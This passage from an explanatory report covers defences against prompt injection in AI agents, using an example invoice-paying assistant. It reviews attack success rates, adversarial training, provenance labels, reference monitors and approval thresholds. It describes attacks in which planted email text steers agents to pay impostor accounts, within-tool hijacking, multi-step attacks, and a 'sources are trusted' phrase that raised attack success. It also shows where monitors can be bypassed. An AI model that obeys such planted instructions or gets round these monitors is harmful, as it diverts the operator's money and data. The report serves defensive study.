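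Removing the passage protects the agent completely when the detector catches an attack, because the model can't follow instructions it never reads. But a false alarm deletes evidence. If the detector removes an email about a credit note, the assistant may pay the full invoice without any sign that something is missing. An operator who removes text should therefore leave a visible note in its place and keep the original where an employee can read it. Removal is better suited to material the task doesn't need, such as the comments under a web page, than to invoices.

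Stopping the agent is the safest response when the next step would be harmful and hard to undo, but it is also the most disruptive. At the invented rates above, the assistant would stop unnecessarily about 20 times a month. Claude Code stops and turns to the user only after the classifier that checks actions has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in the session. An alarm from the probe doesn't stop it. If no user is available, the software ends the process.

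The purchasing assistant can combine the three. After an alarm, it might continue to read and draft with a warning in its prompt, but hold any payment that depends on the flagged email until an employee has looked at it. That way, most false alarms cause only a short delay for an employee and no loss of information.

### What recent models let through

An attack success rate means little unless readers know the setting, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. VentureBeat reports an example from the system card, or test report, that Anthropic released for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment without safeguards, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6 percent without safeguards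 and 57.1 percent with them.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model performed similarly to or better than its predecessor, Opus 5, on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic ran the card's agent tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. The card also reports that Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models tested, so resisting prompt injection is evidently separate from refusing harmful requests.

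For Opus 5 itself, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces figures from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan:

| Model | Attacker succeeds on one attempt | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | – | 20.0% |

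Anthropic, which sells the model that performed best, published this comparison. If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2 percent chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3 percent of the time. The measured rate is a little lower, at 2.0 percent, probably because some test cases resist repeated attempts better than others. That is still ten times the rate for a single attempt. An attacker who can write to a public mailbox can make far more than 15 attempts, so the 15-attempt column matters more to the operator of a purchasing assistant.

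The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, in a separate test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. It could be higher, because real attackers don't choose their attacks at random.

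In an older browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4 percent of the time with improved safeguards. These percentages count single attempts, so the share of environments where at least one attempt succeeded may be considerably higher. PYMNTS described a 1 percent success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

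These figures apply to particular model versions and go out of date quickly. Seven weeks after the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic announced two newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Whether training can solve the problem

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that prompt injection will ever be fully solved, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues expected their trained models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks, and left open whether any model could become robust enough for high-stakes work as an agent.

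Attackers who adapt to a defence do better than fixed tests suggest. Guo and colleagues had 127 paid testers attack GPT-5-Mini before and after training. The testers could refine their attacks and shared a bounty for each kind of task they broke. The tasks resembled those used in training, such as keeping a PIN secret, and did not involve payments. The testers succeeded on 36.2 percent of tasks against the original model and 11.7 percent against the trained version, despite making more attempts per task against the trained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). The researchers also trained an attacker model against the trained version, and the attacker's success rate kept rising as its training continued.

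The case for training is that it clearly works better each year. On Gray Swan's benchmark, less than half as many attacks succeeded within 15 attempts against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. Guo and colleagues also see promise in training the attacker and the defender at the same time, which they have not yet tried. But training offers no guarantee. We know only how often a trained model failed against the attacks that somebody tried, whereas the voting methods for retrieved documents come with a proof that covers anything a limited number of false documents might contain. On present evidence, the sceptics are right that no operator should let a payment depend on the model's resistance alone.

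Lower rates still help because they leave less for the later checks to catch. Suppose the assistant receives 500 emails a year that contain instructions to pay a stranger. A model that follows 20 percent of them proposes 100 bad payments, and one that follows 2 percent proposes 10. If an employee catches 95 percent of bad payments, five a year get through with the first model and about one every two years with the second. The employee's job is also easier to do well with 10 bad payments a year than with 100.

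This arithmetic assumes that the employee is no more likely to miss the payments that fooled the model. Layers of software often share weaknesses, and Natanzi and Tang warn that separate defences rarely combine well. When Guo and colleagues had a second copy of the trained model check its responses, the testers' success rate fell from 11.7 to 7.1 percent, a useful but small reduction for a whole extra layer. The second copy read the same conversation, including the attacker's message. Anthropic tries to avoid this overlap by hiding tool results from the classifier that checks actions, so that it never sees text that misled the agent.

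### Instructions the user wants followed

Some tool results contain instructions that the agent ought to follow. For example, when a user asks a coding agent to set up a project, the agent opens the project's setup file and finds a list of commands it needs to run. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be protected from malicious commands in that file, but it couldn't complete the setup. Wallace and colleagues classed "Click here" as an aligned instruction when it appeared beside a link to the score the user wanted. They still trained their model to ignore all instructions in tool results, and left a finer distinction to later work.

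Anthropic makes an exception of this kind in the rules for its action classifier. By default, Claude Code may install packages already declared in the project's own manifest, the file that lists the software the project needs. The rules block code that the agent has copied from an outside project.

The purchasing assistant faces a milder version of the same difficulty. Halden's invoice may contain a request to quote the invoice number in the payment reference, which any clerk would do. It may also contain a request to send back a copy of the purchase contract. The first request fills in a detail of a payment the user ordered, while the second adds an action nobody at the company asked for. A workable rule for the assistant's standing instructions is that an email may supply details for a step the user requested, but may not add a step. Details that decide where money goes, such as an account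 number, must still be confirmed against the register.

The same rule lets the coding agent run the commands in the setup file, because the user requested those steps by asking for the installation. Whether this is safe depends on who could have edited the file. The model can't determine that from the text, so the software around it has to record where the file came from.

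## Tying permissions to where the data came from

Software around the model can record where each piece of data came from and use that record to decide which tool calls to allow. When the purchasing assistant proposes a payment, the harness sends the proposal to a separate program that holds the company's policy. This program, which security engineers call a reference monitor, either passes the call to the payment system or blocks it.

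The model has no tool for editing the policy, so an attacker who takes over the model completely can still only propose calls. The monitor checks only what a call would do and where its contents came from, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. But it protects only the calls that pass through it, so an assistant that could also reach the bank through a browser with a saved login could bypass the monitor.

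### The label rule

The monitor attaches a trust label to every piece of data the agent handles, to show how far the company trusts its source. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the standard scheme, which researchers call information-flow control and have studied since the 1970s. The simplest version has two labels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). New data takes the least trusted label of anything used to make it. If a program or a model makes a value z from x and y, then

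label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

where T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes a U gives U.

The rule is deliberately cautious. If a model has read both the register and an email and then writes down an account number, that number is untrusted, even if it is an exact copy of the register entry. This is because the rule does not involve working out which text the model relied on.

A tool call has a label for the decision to make it and a label for each argument. The decision takes the label of everything in the model's context at that moment. For actions with real consequences, Kolluri and colleagues require both a trusted decision and trusted values for the arguments the policy names. Harmless calls, such as a mailbox search, always go ahead.

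In the purchasing assistant, the payment tool could require a trusted decision and a trusted account number, but accept an untrusted amount up to a limit, because only the invoice states the amount. When the user types "Pay the October invoice from Halden Paper", the task proceeds as follows:

1. The assistant looks up Halden in the supplier register. Finance staff maintain the register, so the company has labelled its account numbers trusted.
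2. The assistant finds the invoice in the mailbox. Emails are untrusted, so the software stores this one under a name such as EMAIL_1 and shows the planning model only the name.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts an amount and an account number. Both values inherit the email's untrusted label.
4. If the assistant proposes a payment to the account number from the email, the monitor refuses, because that number is untrusted.
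5. If the assistant proposes a payment to the account number from the register, the monitor allows it. The number is trusted, and so is the decision to pay, since the planning model has seen only the user's request and the register.

This result holds even if the email contains a persuasive story about a new bank or an order to ignore the register. But the result depends on hiding the email from the planning model. If that model had read the email, all its later decisions would be untrusted, and the monitor would also refuse the payment in step 5.

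Labels can also protect secrets. Each document carries a list of people who may read it, and text made from two documents may go only to people on both lists. The monitor allows an outgoing email only if every recipient may read everything in it. If an impostor writes from an address one letter away from Halden's and asks for the purchase contract, the monitor blocks the reply because the address isn't on the contract's list. In Kolluri and colleagues' design, the monitor can waive this check when the agent decided to send before it read anything untrusted, so a user can still order the assistant to send a document to someone new.

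### How much the agent may do after reading

The most restrictive design lets the model choose only from a list of complete actions that the company wrote in advance, and never shows the model the results. If a user asks what the company owes Halden, a supplier, the model picks "list unpaid invoices for a supplier", and ordinary software displays the list. Text in an email can't influence the model, although it can still mislead the person who reads it on the screen. The model also can't do tasks that require reading the results, such as finding the amount on an invoice.

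An agent gains some freedom if it may write its own plan, as long as it does so before it reads any untrusted data. The model lists the tool calls that the request needs, and the software refuses any call outside the list. An email can't add a step, such as forwarding a contract, but it can still supply the details of the planned steps. For example, if the plan is to find an invoice and pay it, an email could supply an impostor's account number, and the software would still allow the payment.

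Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, call this within-tool hijacking, because the attacker keeps the expected tool and changes only a detail such as the recipient. They tested IPIGuard, a defence that plans a graph of tool calls in advance and allows a few additions later. Attacks on an agent using Qwen3-max succeeded 1.8 percent of the time on AgentDojo, a common benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and 45.4 percent of the time on AgentLAB, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to IPIGuard controlling which tools run, and in what order, without firmly checking their arguments.

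The next design, which Willison described in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern, divides the work between two models, as in the payment example above. One model, the planner, calls tools but sees only the names of untrusted documents. A second, quarantined model reads the documents and has no tools. A hostile email can still control what the quarantined model extracts, and therefore any tool argument filled with that text. In Willison's original version, the quarantined model may also return to the planner an answer from a short fixed list, such as "invoice", "query" or "complaint". A hostile email can then cause the wrong answer to be returned, but only one from the list.

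CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, adds labels to this division of work. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program. A custom interpreter runs the program, tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the tags before every tool call. This lets the assistant handle trusted and untrusted values in the same task, while the interpreter can keep the untrusted ones out of a payment. An email can still influence the wording of a requested summary and any argument that the policy leaves open, such as the amount. It can't change the plan, even when the task requires a change. If Halden's email explains that the company must confirm a delivery on a website before the invoice falls due, CaMeL can't add that step.

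FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, lets the planning model read an untrusted document in full. The model's context then becomes untrusted, and the monitor refuses any further consequential calls or sends them to a person for approval. Before it reads a document, the agent is about as well protected as in CaMeL. Afterwards, the document can influence everything the planner writes and every harmless call it makes, but it can't trigger a payment. This suits a task like reading a long complaint from Halden and drafting a reply, where what to do depends on what the complaint says and the draft is easy to delete.

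### Planning with the policy in view

CaMeL and FIDES don't give their planning models the policy, so an agent can open an email it didn't need to read and lose the ability to make payments without approval. Kolluri and colleagues, some of whom also worked on FIDES, built an agent called Prudentia to avoid this. They added each tool's policy to its description and showed the planner its current label. Before opening a document, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the tool calls it intends to make afterwards.

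Prudentia can also prompt the user to endorse a document, which changes its label to trusted. Suppose a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential call. The user would have to approve all ten calls if the agent read the email without an endorsement, but endorsing the email first reduces this to one decision.

To measure the benefit, Kolluri and colleagues counted how many approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and how many tasks it could finish without any. They averaged five runs. The table shows the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

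| Agent | Tasks completed without any approval | Total approvals on completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, with approval for every consequential call | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, FIDES completed 75.7 percent of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with 36.8 approvals, and Prudentia completed 73.2 percent with 19.2. FIDES therefore needed roughly one approval for every two completed tasks, and Prudentia one for every four.

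On WASP, a benchmark in which agents use copies of GitLab and Reddit, attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 percent of cases, depending on the model and the site. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, which the agent could do without reading what strangers had written. Many of the assistant's tasks will be harder.

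The experiments provide little evidence of how well approval works. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve each legitimate call and stop each malicious one. They acknowledge that people who see many prompts start approving without reading. Endorsement increases the consequences of each decision, because an employee who skims a supplier's email and endorses it makes every sentence in it trusted. An operator could reasonably allow endorsement for drafting and scheduling while requiring that account numbers come from the register.

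Kolluri and colleagues also object to how earlier studies measured the loss in task completion from labels, which those studies put at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo. The studies counted a task as failed if the protected agent needed any approval, but let the unprotected agent make any number of consequential calls. A company that would never let an unprotected agent pay invoices alone should compare the two agents by how much supervision each needs.

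### What the 2026 systems change

ToolFence ties each sensitive argument to a particular source. Before the agent reads anything, a separate model uses the user's request and a reviewed list of tools to write a permission for each call the task needs. For each sensitive argument, the permission gives either an exact value, taken from the request or a trusted record, or the one tool result that may supply the value. It also limits how many times the agent may make the call. For example, a user asks the agent to pay 100 dollars to the recipient named in a certain bill, and another tool's output contains an order to pay the same sum to someone else. ToolFence's monitor refuses that second payment because the recipient didn't come from the bill. If the agent needs a step that the permissions omit, another model decides whether to add it.

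Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing each of these parts with Llama 3.3 70B. Removing the checks on arguments raised attack success from 5.1 to 24.0 percent. Removing the option to add steps left attack success about the same, but lowered the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 44.3 to 35.8 percent. The argument checks therefore provide most of the security, while the option to add steps mainly helps the agent complete tasks.

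*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) accepts or rejects a value based on whether a trusted source supports it, rather than on which text the model read before producing it. The policy's author marks the user's request and selected fields as trusted, and lists the arguments that need protection. The monitor rejects a protected argument if it appears only in untrusted text. If an email and the register contain the same account number, the monitor can allow the payment even though the assistant has read the email, whereas the strict label rule would refuse it. The looser rule seems reasonable for a recipient, because the money goes to the same account either way. But the monitor should also check that the number belongs to the right supplier. Otherwise, an email could steer Halden's money to another registered supplier whose number the assistant had looked up earlier. AgentCap has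 other conditions, such as permissions that expire within seconds and a numeric trust score for each agent.

The distinguishing feature of *Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is a monitor whose core has computer-checked mathematical proofs. The core is written in Lean, a language for writing programs together with proofs about them. The proofs show, among other things, that the core never lets a call exceed the limits on its use. They don't cover the ordinary Python code that translates the policy and runs the tools.

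The proofs also help when a company changes its policy, because permissions with limited uses can interact in surprising ways. Suppose one permission allows a single payment to another supplier, Brook, and a second allows a single payment to Halden. Someone widens the first permission to cover both suppliers, and the monitor always uses the first permission that fits. If the assistant pays Halden first, it uses up the wider permission, and the monitor then blocks the payment to Brook. The assistant could also pay Halden twice. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test their checker. It certified all 21 that kept every existing workflow working and none of the 30 that broke one. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit on sending a report from one to two breaks no workflow but allows the assistant to send a second copy.

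*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) starts by trusting only the user's request and widens what the agent may trust as the task proceeds. A small trained model splits each tool result into passages and admits those that the task needs, such as a verification code for a login. Each admitted passage then helps the model judge the next result. This suits open-ended tasks, in which outside text often contains steps the agent has to follow. But it returns the decision about trust to a model, which text can mislead. When Zhang and Lu added a sentence before the attackers' instructions claiming that all the following sources were trusted and useful, attack success rose from 3.6 to 12.1 percent. The model also judges relevance rather than truth, so it might well admit an email about Halden's new bank account.

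### Task success and attack success together

The table gives task completion and attack success, rounded to whole percentages, with the unprotected agent's figure first and the protected agent's second. AgentDyn is a benchmark of open-ended tasks.

| System | Benchmark and model | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 55 → 62 | 21 → 0 |
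| CaMeL | AgentDojo, Qwen3-max | 55 → 45 | 21 → 0 |
| ToolFence | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 35 → 50 | 76 → 29 |
| CaMeL | AgentLAB, Qwen3-max | 35 → 32 | 76 → 35 |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 74 → 75 | 46 → 5 |
| AgentCap | AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 76 → 75 | 33 → 0 |
| ATrust | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 61 → 67 | 47 → 1 |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 61 → 33 | 47 → 0 |
| ATrust | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 56 → 61 | 38 → 4 |
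| CaMeL | AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 56 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

Completion can rise under protection because planted instructions no longer distract the agent. The new systems can't be ranked from these figures because the researchers used different models and sets of attacks, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test only once. The CaMeL figures come from the developers of ToolFence and ATrust, who had an interest in showing that their own systems were better. Even so, both groups found that CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed far fewer tasks. Li and colleagues also found that CaMeL took about 13 times as long to run as an unprotected agent, while ToolFence took 1.6 times as long.

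The task completion rate without attacks also matters, because the assistant won't be attacked on most days. On AgentDojo, ToolFence lowered this rate from 66.3 to 64.3 percent with Qwen3-max, and AgentCap lowered it by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent, another benchmark, AgentCap lowered it by 11.7 points with GPT-4o.

The AgentLAB results are the most worrying, because every defence tested let many attacks through. The attacker spreads an instruction over several records, so the harmful step looks like a necessary part of the task. In ToolFence, the model that adds missing permissions may then grant one that is too broad. A company can reduce this risk by never letting a model add permission to make payments.

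Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues ran a smaller trial of Agenra, in which attackers tried to make agents send out a private report. Without protection, an agent using the model Qwen sent the report in 15 of 20 attacks, and one using Hermes in 1 of 20. Agenra reduced both figures to zero, but so did a simple guard the researchers wrote by hand. The trial therefore supports enforcement outside the model in general, but doesn't show a benefit from the proofs. The attacks still disrupted the agents' work. With or without a guard, Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 attacked tasks and Hermes 10, though both completed all five tasks in each condition without attacks.

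### What current products enforce

Kolluri and colleagues say that OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Computer Use and GitHub Copilot rely on a person to confirm consequential actions. Copilot Chat in the Visual Studio Code editor, for instance, reads without asking but asks before making other calls. Claude Code also has controls outside the model, which let users allow or deny particular tools, commands, file paths and web domains, or restrict the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer. All these permissions depend on what a call does, whereas in CaMeL or FIDES they would depend on where the values in the call came from.

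Many written rules have no such control behind them. Developers give Claude Code standing instructions in a plain text file called CLAUDE.md, and the model treats them as advice. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files to see how many of their security rules matched an existing Claude Code control. A rule like "never run npm publish" has a match because users can deny that command, which releases a software package, but a rule like "never commit secrets" has none because no built-in control inspects file contents.

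Yan searched the files for words such as "must" and "never", and used a language model to classify the resulting 4,661 passages. The model marked 870 as security rules and found a matching control for 144 of them, or 16.6 percent. Two security practitioners then labelled a sample of 180 passages without seeing the model's labels. They settled their disagreements and counted a control as a match only if it covered the whole rule. After this correction, the estimate fell to 4.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 6.7, because the model had often counted partial matches. For example, a user can enforce "run npm publish only when cutting a release" partially by blocking the command or requiring approval every time, but no control can detect whether a release is under way.

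The choice of standard matters more than sampling error here, since one practitioner applying a looser standard got 14.3 percent. The search also found only about two-thirds of the security rules in the files, and the rest may match built-in controls at a different rate. A rule without a built-in control isn't necessarily unprotected, because a team can write its own check, but neither the file nor the agent shows which rules have one. An operator who writes "pay only accounts in the register" in the assistant's instructions should test the rule by proposing a payment that breaks it and confirming that the software refuses.

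### Where provenance stops helping

Labels spread through a session. If one session handles twenty invoices and the planning model opens the first email, every later payment needs approval, even if it has nothing to do with that email. A company can limit this by starting a fresh session for each invoice and opening emails only in the quarantined model. Drafts and notes that the assistant saves should keep the labels of the emails they draw on. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave the tracking of labels through an agent's long-term memory to future work.

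Someone also has to write the policy, and the monitor will enforce any mistakes in it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote theirs by hand, from the tool descriptions and the users' tasks. Many of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o used an argument the policy didn't protect or a field nobody had labelled. An automatic check also found that two rules in one of their policies conflicted, so no agent could ever delete a customer record. Letting a model write the policy saves effort but may make the agent less useful. Progent, a system that does this, completed 68.0 percent of AgentDojo tasks when there were no attacks, compared with 78.4 percent for AgentCap, because Progent's policies often ruled out legitimate values that the model hadn't predicted.

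A trusted tool can return text written by a stranger. The bank's own software produces the company's account statement, but anyone who sends the company one cent can write what they like in the payment reference. The policy therefore has to label individual fields, treating the amount received as trusted and the reference as untrusted. The supplier register needs the same treatment if staff paste emails into its notes field. Even a properly labelled field can be wrong. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues point out that a trust label records only that someone declared a source trusted. If a thief has altered the directory that supplies an address, the monitor will follow its rule correctly and the report will still go to the thief.

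Even the user's request, the most trusted source, can contain a false fact. In one test of ToolFence, the monitor allowed 5 of 285 unauthorised calls, all in a single task where the user's request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's. The purchasing assistant would fail in the same way if an employee believed a fraudulent phone call and typed the new account number into the request. The company can prevent this by accepting account numbers only from the register, whatever the user types, and by having a second person approve changes to the register.

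False facts also pass through any field that the policy lets untrusted data fill. The assistant accepts the amount from an untrusted email, so a thief with access to Halden's mailbox could change 4,000 euros to 4,900, and the monitor would allow the payment if it was below the limit. The money would go to Halden's real account, which makes the trick less profitable, but the company would still have overpaid. A typing error would have the same effect. The monitor can compare the amount with a purchase order if there is one. Otherwise, the limit caps the company's loss on each payment.

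## Setting quality thresholds that select permissions

Even with provenance rules, the policy must specify when an amount taken from an email or a scanned invoice is reliable enough to pay without an employee checking it. A common proposal is to compute a score and let the payment go ahead if the score meets a threshold. Otherwise, the software refers it to an employee or blocks it.

### Three kinds of score

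Researchers use words like "trust" and "confidence" for at least three different numbers. An input score estimates how reliable a document or data source is. A clean PDF from a supplier's usual address might get 0.95, and a blurred scan from an unknown sender 0.3. An agent score summarises the agent's record, rising after normal calls and falling after suspicious ones. A need score is a classifier's estimate of how likely a task is to require a certain permission. For the payment tool, the need score should be very high for "Pay the October invoice from Halden Paper" and very low for "Summarise this month's emails from Halden".

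A high value for one of these can't make up for a low value for another. An assistant with a spotless record can still receive a forged invoice, and paying it still requires the payment tool. The number a company most needs is the probability p that a particular payment, of a particular amount to a particular account, is correct, and none of the three values is that probability.

### Three proposed rules

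Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of research on agent security, divide the trust in a proposed action by its risk:

ratio = T / R

T is the product of five factors: the reliability of the data's source, the model's certainty, the consistency of its answers across several attempts at the same question, the trustworthiness of the tool, and the safety of what the tool returns. R is the largest of three risks: how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo, and how far the damage could spread. The software allows the action if the ratio reaches an upper cut-off, refuses it if the ratio is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the user.

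In one example from Shi and colleagues, a web page advertisement contains a hidden instruction for a phone assistant to transfer money. They give the source a reliability of 0.1, the reading of the text a certainty of 0.9, the intention to transfer money a trust of 0.3, and the transfer a risk of 1.0. The ratio is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.027, far below their cut-off of 1.5. They chose these numbers themselves, so the example illustrates the formula without testing it. Under the rule, the system should refuse when the ratio is that low, but in the example it asks the user whether to proceed.

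Another problem with the formula is that, if no trust factor can exceed 1, an action with a risk of 1.0 can never reach a ratio of 1.5, however good the evidence for the action. A company could always ask about bank transfers, which may be sensible, without calculating anything. Shi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to organise existing research, not as a rigid guide.

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025), a paper from Cisco, sets separate thresholds for risk and uncertainty. A language model, acting as a judge, reads the agent's goal and a list of tools with their risk scores, then writes the permissions that the task needs. The risk of the task is the highest score among those tools. The judge also estimates its own uncertainty, or the software can run it several times and measure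 how much its answers differ. If either the risk or the uncertainty exceeds its threshold, a security officer reviews the request. Otherwise the software approves it, so the rule itself never refuses a request.

Fleming and colleagues give two hypothetical cases, with thresholds of 8 out of 10 for risk and 0.6 for uncertainty. In the first, an agent must wait for an officer before changing a firewall (risk 9.5) in response to an unfamiliar attack (uncertainty 0.75). In the second, an agent with an uncertainty of 0.10 can count new sales leads (risk 3) and post the total in a chat channel (risk 2) without waiting.

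Under this rule, certainty can't offset a high risk, whereas under the trust-to-risk ratio it sometimes can. Each tool has a single risk score that applies to every call, so a payment of 40 euros gets the same score as one of 40,000. If a company gave its payment tool a score of 8.5, an officer would have to review every payment. With a score of 7.5, risk alone would never trigger a review.

AgentCap, the authorisation system that checks whether a trusted source supports each protected argument, also keeps a trust score for each agent, which starts at 0.8 by default. A normal outcome raises a score t to t + 0.01 × (1 − t), and an anomaly multiplies it by 0.7. An anomaly is a call that AgentCap refuses, or a completed call that the surrounding software flags. Starting from the default, three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.56, then 0.39, then 0.27. The agent can no longer change anything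 after the second anomaly and goes into a sandbox after the third.

In Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's banking policy, a payment requires a trust score of at least 0.8. A single anomaly lowers even a perfect score of 1 to 0.7, so it suspends payments whatever the agent's record. An agent that drops from 0.8 to 0.56 needs 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. The policy also requires the agent to check the balance before paying, so an agent that did these steps in the wrong order might be unable to pay anyone for days.

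Of these three groups, only Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have run their rule. They tried 23 settings, changing one number at a time. Agents entered the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial still went through. This shows how quickly the rule reacts, but not whether agents with low scores are more likely to make a bad payment. A new agent starts exactly at the payment threshold, so the trust score wouldn't stop it from paying the first forged invoice it received. The score is more useful against an attacker who needs several attempts.

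### Deriving thresholds from costs

A company can work out its thresholds from what right and wrong decisions cost. Suppose a correct action brings a gain of B, a wrong one causes a loss of L, and a review costs c. Assume for now that the reviewer never errs, and so approves every correct action and stops every wrong one. The average results are then:

- act without asking: pB − (1 − p)L
- ask a reviewer: pB − c
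- refuse: 0

Acting is better than asking when the expected loss, (1 − p)L, is smaller than the cost of a review, c, which means p is above 1 − c/L. Asking is better than refusing when p is above c/B.

In one example, making a 4,000-euro payment promptly and correctly is worth 40 euros in saved work and early-payment discounts, a review costs 8 euros, and a wrong payment loses the full 4,000. The assistant should pay without asking only if p is above 1 − 8/4,000 = 0.998, refuse if p is below 8/40 = 0.2, and ask if p is between those values. The table applies the same gain and review cost to other actions.

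| Action | Loss if wrong (euros) | Refuse below | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | 20 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Pay 40 euros | 40 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pay 400 euros | 400 | 0.2 | 0.98 |
| Pay 4,000 euros | 4,000 | 0.2 | 0.998 |
| Pay 40,000 euros | 40,000 | 0.2 | 0.9998 |

A single threshold for all payments would be too strict for small ones or too lax for large ones. With a perfect reviewer, the threshold for refusing doesn't change with payment size, because the reviewer prevents every loss and asking can waste no more than the 8 euros. Real reviewers miss errors, which changes both thresholds.

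The threshold of 0.998 rules out acting alone even when the assistant is 99 percent likely to be right about a 4,000-euro payment, because acting alone would lose 40 cents on average, while asking would gain 31.60 euros. A company would also struggle to show that its assistant meets this threshold. To be 95 percent confident that no more than one payment in 500 is wrong, it would need about 1,500 correct payments in a row, and future payments would have to resemble them. At a hundred invoices a month, that takes 15 months. Showing with the same confidence that the assistant meets the 0.6 threshold for drafts takes only six correct drafts in a row.

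If a review costs too much, asking is never the best choice. For the draft, this happens once a review costs more than about 13 euros. The company should then act when p is above L/(B + L), which is one third here, and refuse otherwise.

These results also show why the trust-to-risk ratio is a poor substitute for costs. If the possible loss doubles from 4,000 to 8,000 euros, the threshold rises from 0.998 to 0.999, because the company can tolerate half as much doubt. With the ratio, doubling the risk doubles the trust required, say from 0.6 to 1.2, which no evidence could justify.

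### Combining scores

Suppose the assistant's record scores 0.95, the task's need for the payment tool scores 0.95, and the invoice scores 0.1. The average is 0.67, which passes the 0.6 threshold for drafts even though the invoice is probably worthless. The minimum is 0.1, which fails. Averaging is wrong here because all three conditions must hold, and a good record doesn't make the invoice any more likely to be genuine.

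If the scores are probabilities, the chance that every condition holds is at most the lowest score. Three conditions that each hold 99 percent of the time all hold between 97 and 99 percent of the time, depending on how often their failures coincide. So if a payment requires a 0.998 probability that all three conditions hold, a lowest score of 0.998 is not enough. To guarantee this, the three chances of failure should add up to no more than 0.002.

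Multiplying the scores gives the right answer when the conditions are independent. When they overlap, it counts the same weakness more than once. In Shi and colleagues' formula, an untidy web page can lower the scores for both the reliability of the source and the safety of the tool's output. The product also shrinks as factors are added (five factors of 0.95 multiply to only 0.77), so a cut-off that suits three factors would be too strict for five.

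Giving each score its own threshold is often simpler than combining the scores. AgentCap, for example, refuses a call unless all seven of its conditions hold, one of which is the trust score, and it records the exact reason for each refusal. The company can then measure how often the calls that pass every check are correct, and compare that rate with the threshold it derived from costs.

### An experiment with six threshold settings

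Noyan tested thresholds on need scores in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (September 2026). The approach applies least privilege to each task, so an assistant asked to summarise Halden's emails would start without the payment tool. The classifier reads only the task description, so an email that the agent opens later can't influence it. An attacker could still influence it by getting text into the description.

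The data consist of 600 tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task has a label listing which of 15 permissions it needs, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan rated four permissions high risk, eight medium and three low, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 respectively. An agent with all 15 permissions carries 31 risk points.

Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. For comparison, he gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, the list of permissions and six examples, and asked it for a confidence value for each permission. The software granted a permission when the value reached the threshold for that permission's tier. Two of the six settings used one threshold for all permissions, and the other four set higher thresholds for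 riskier ones.

In the table, excess risk is the average number of risk points per task from permissions that the task didn't need. A task counts as blocked if it lacked at least one permission it needed. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the permissions.

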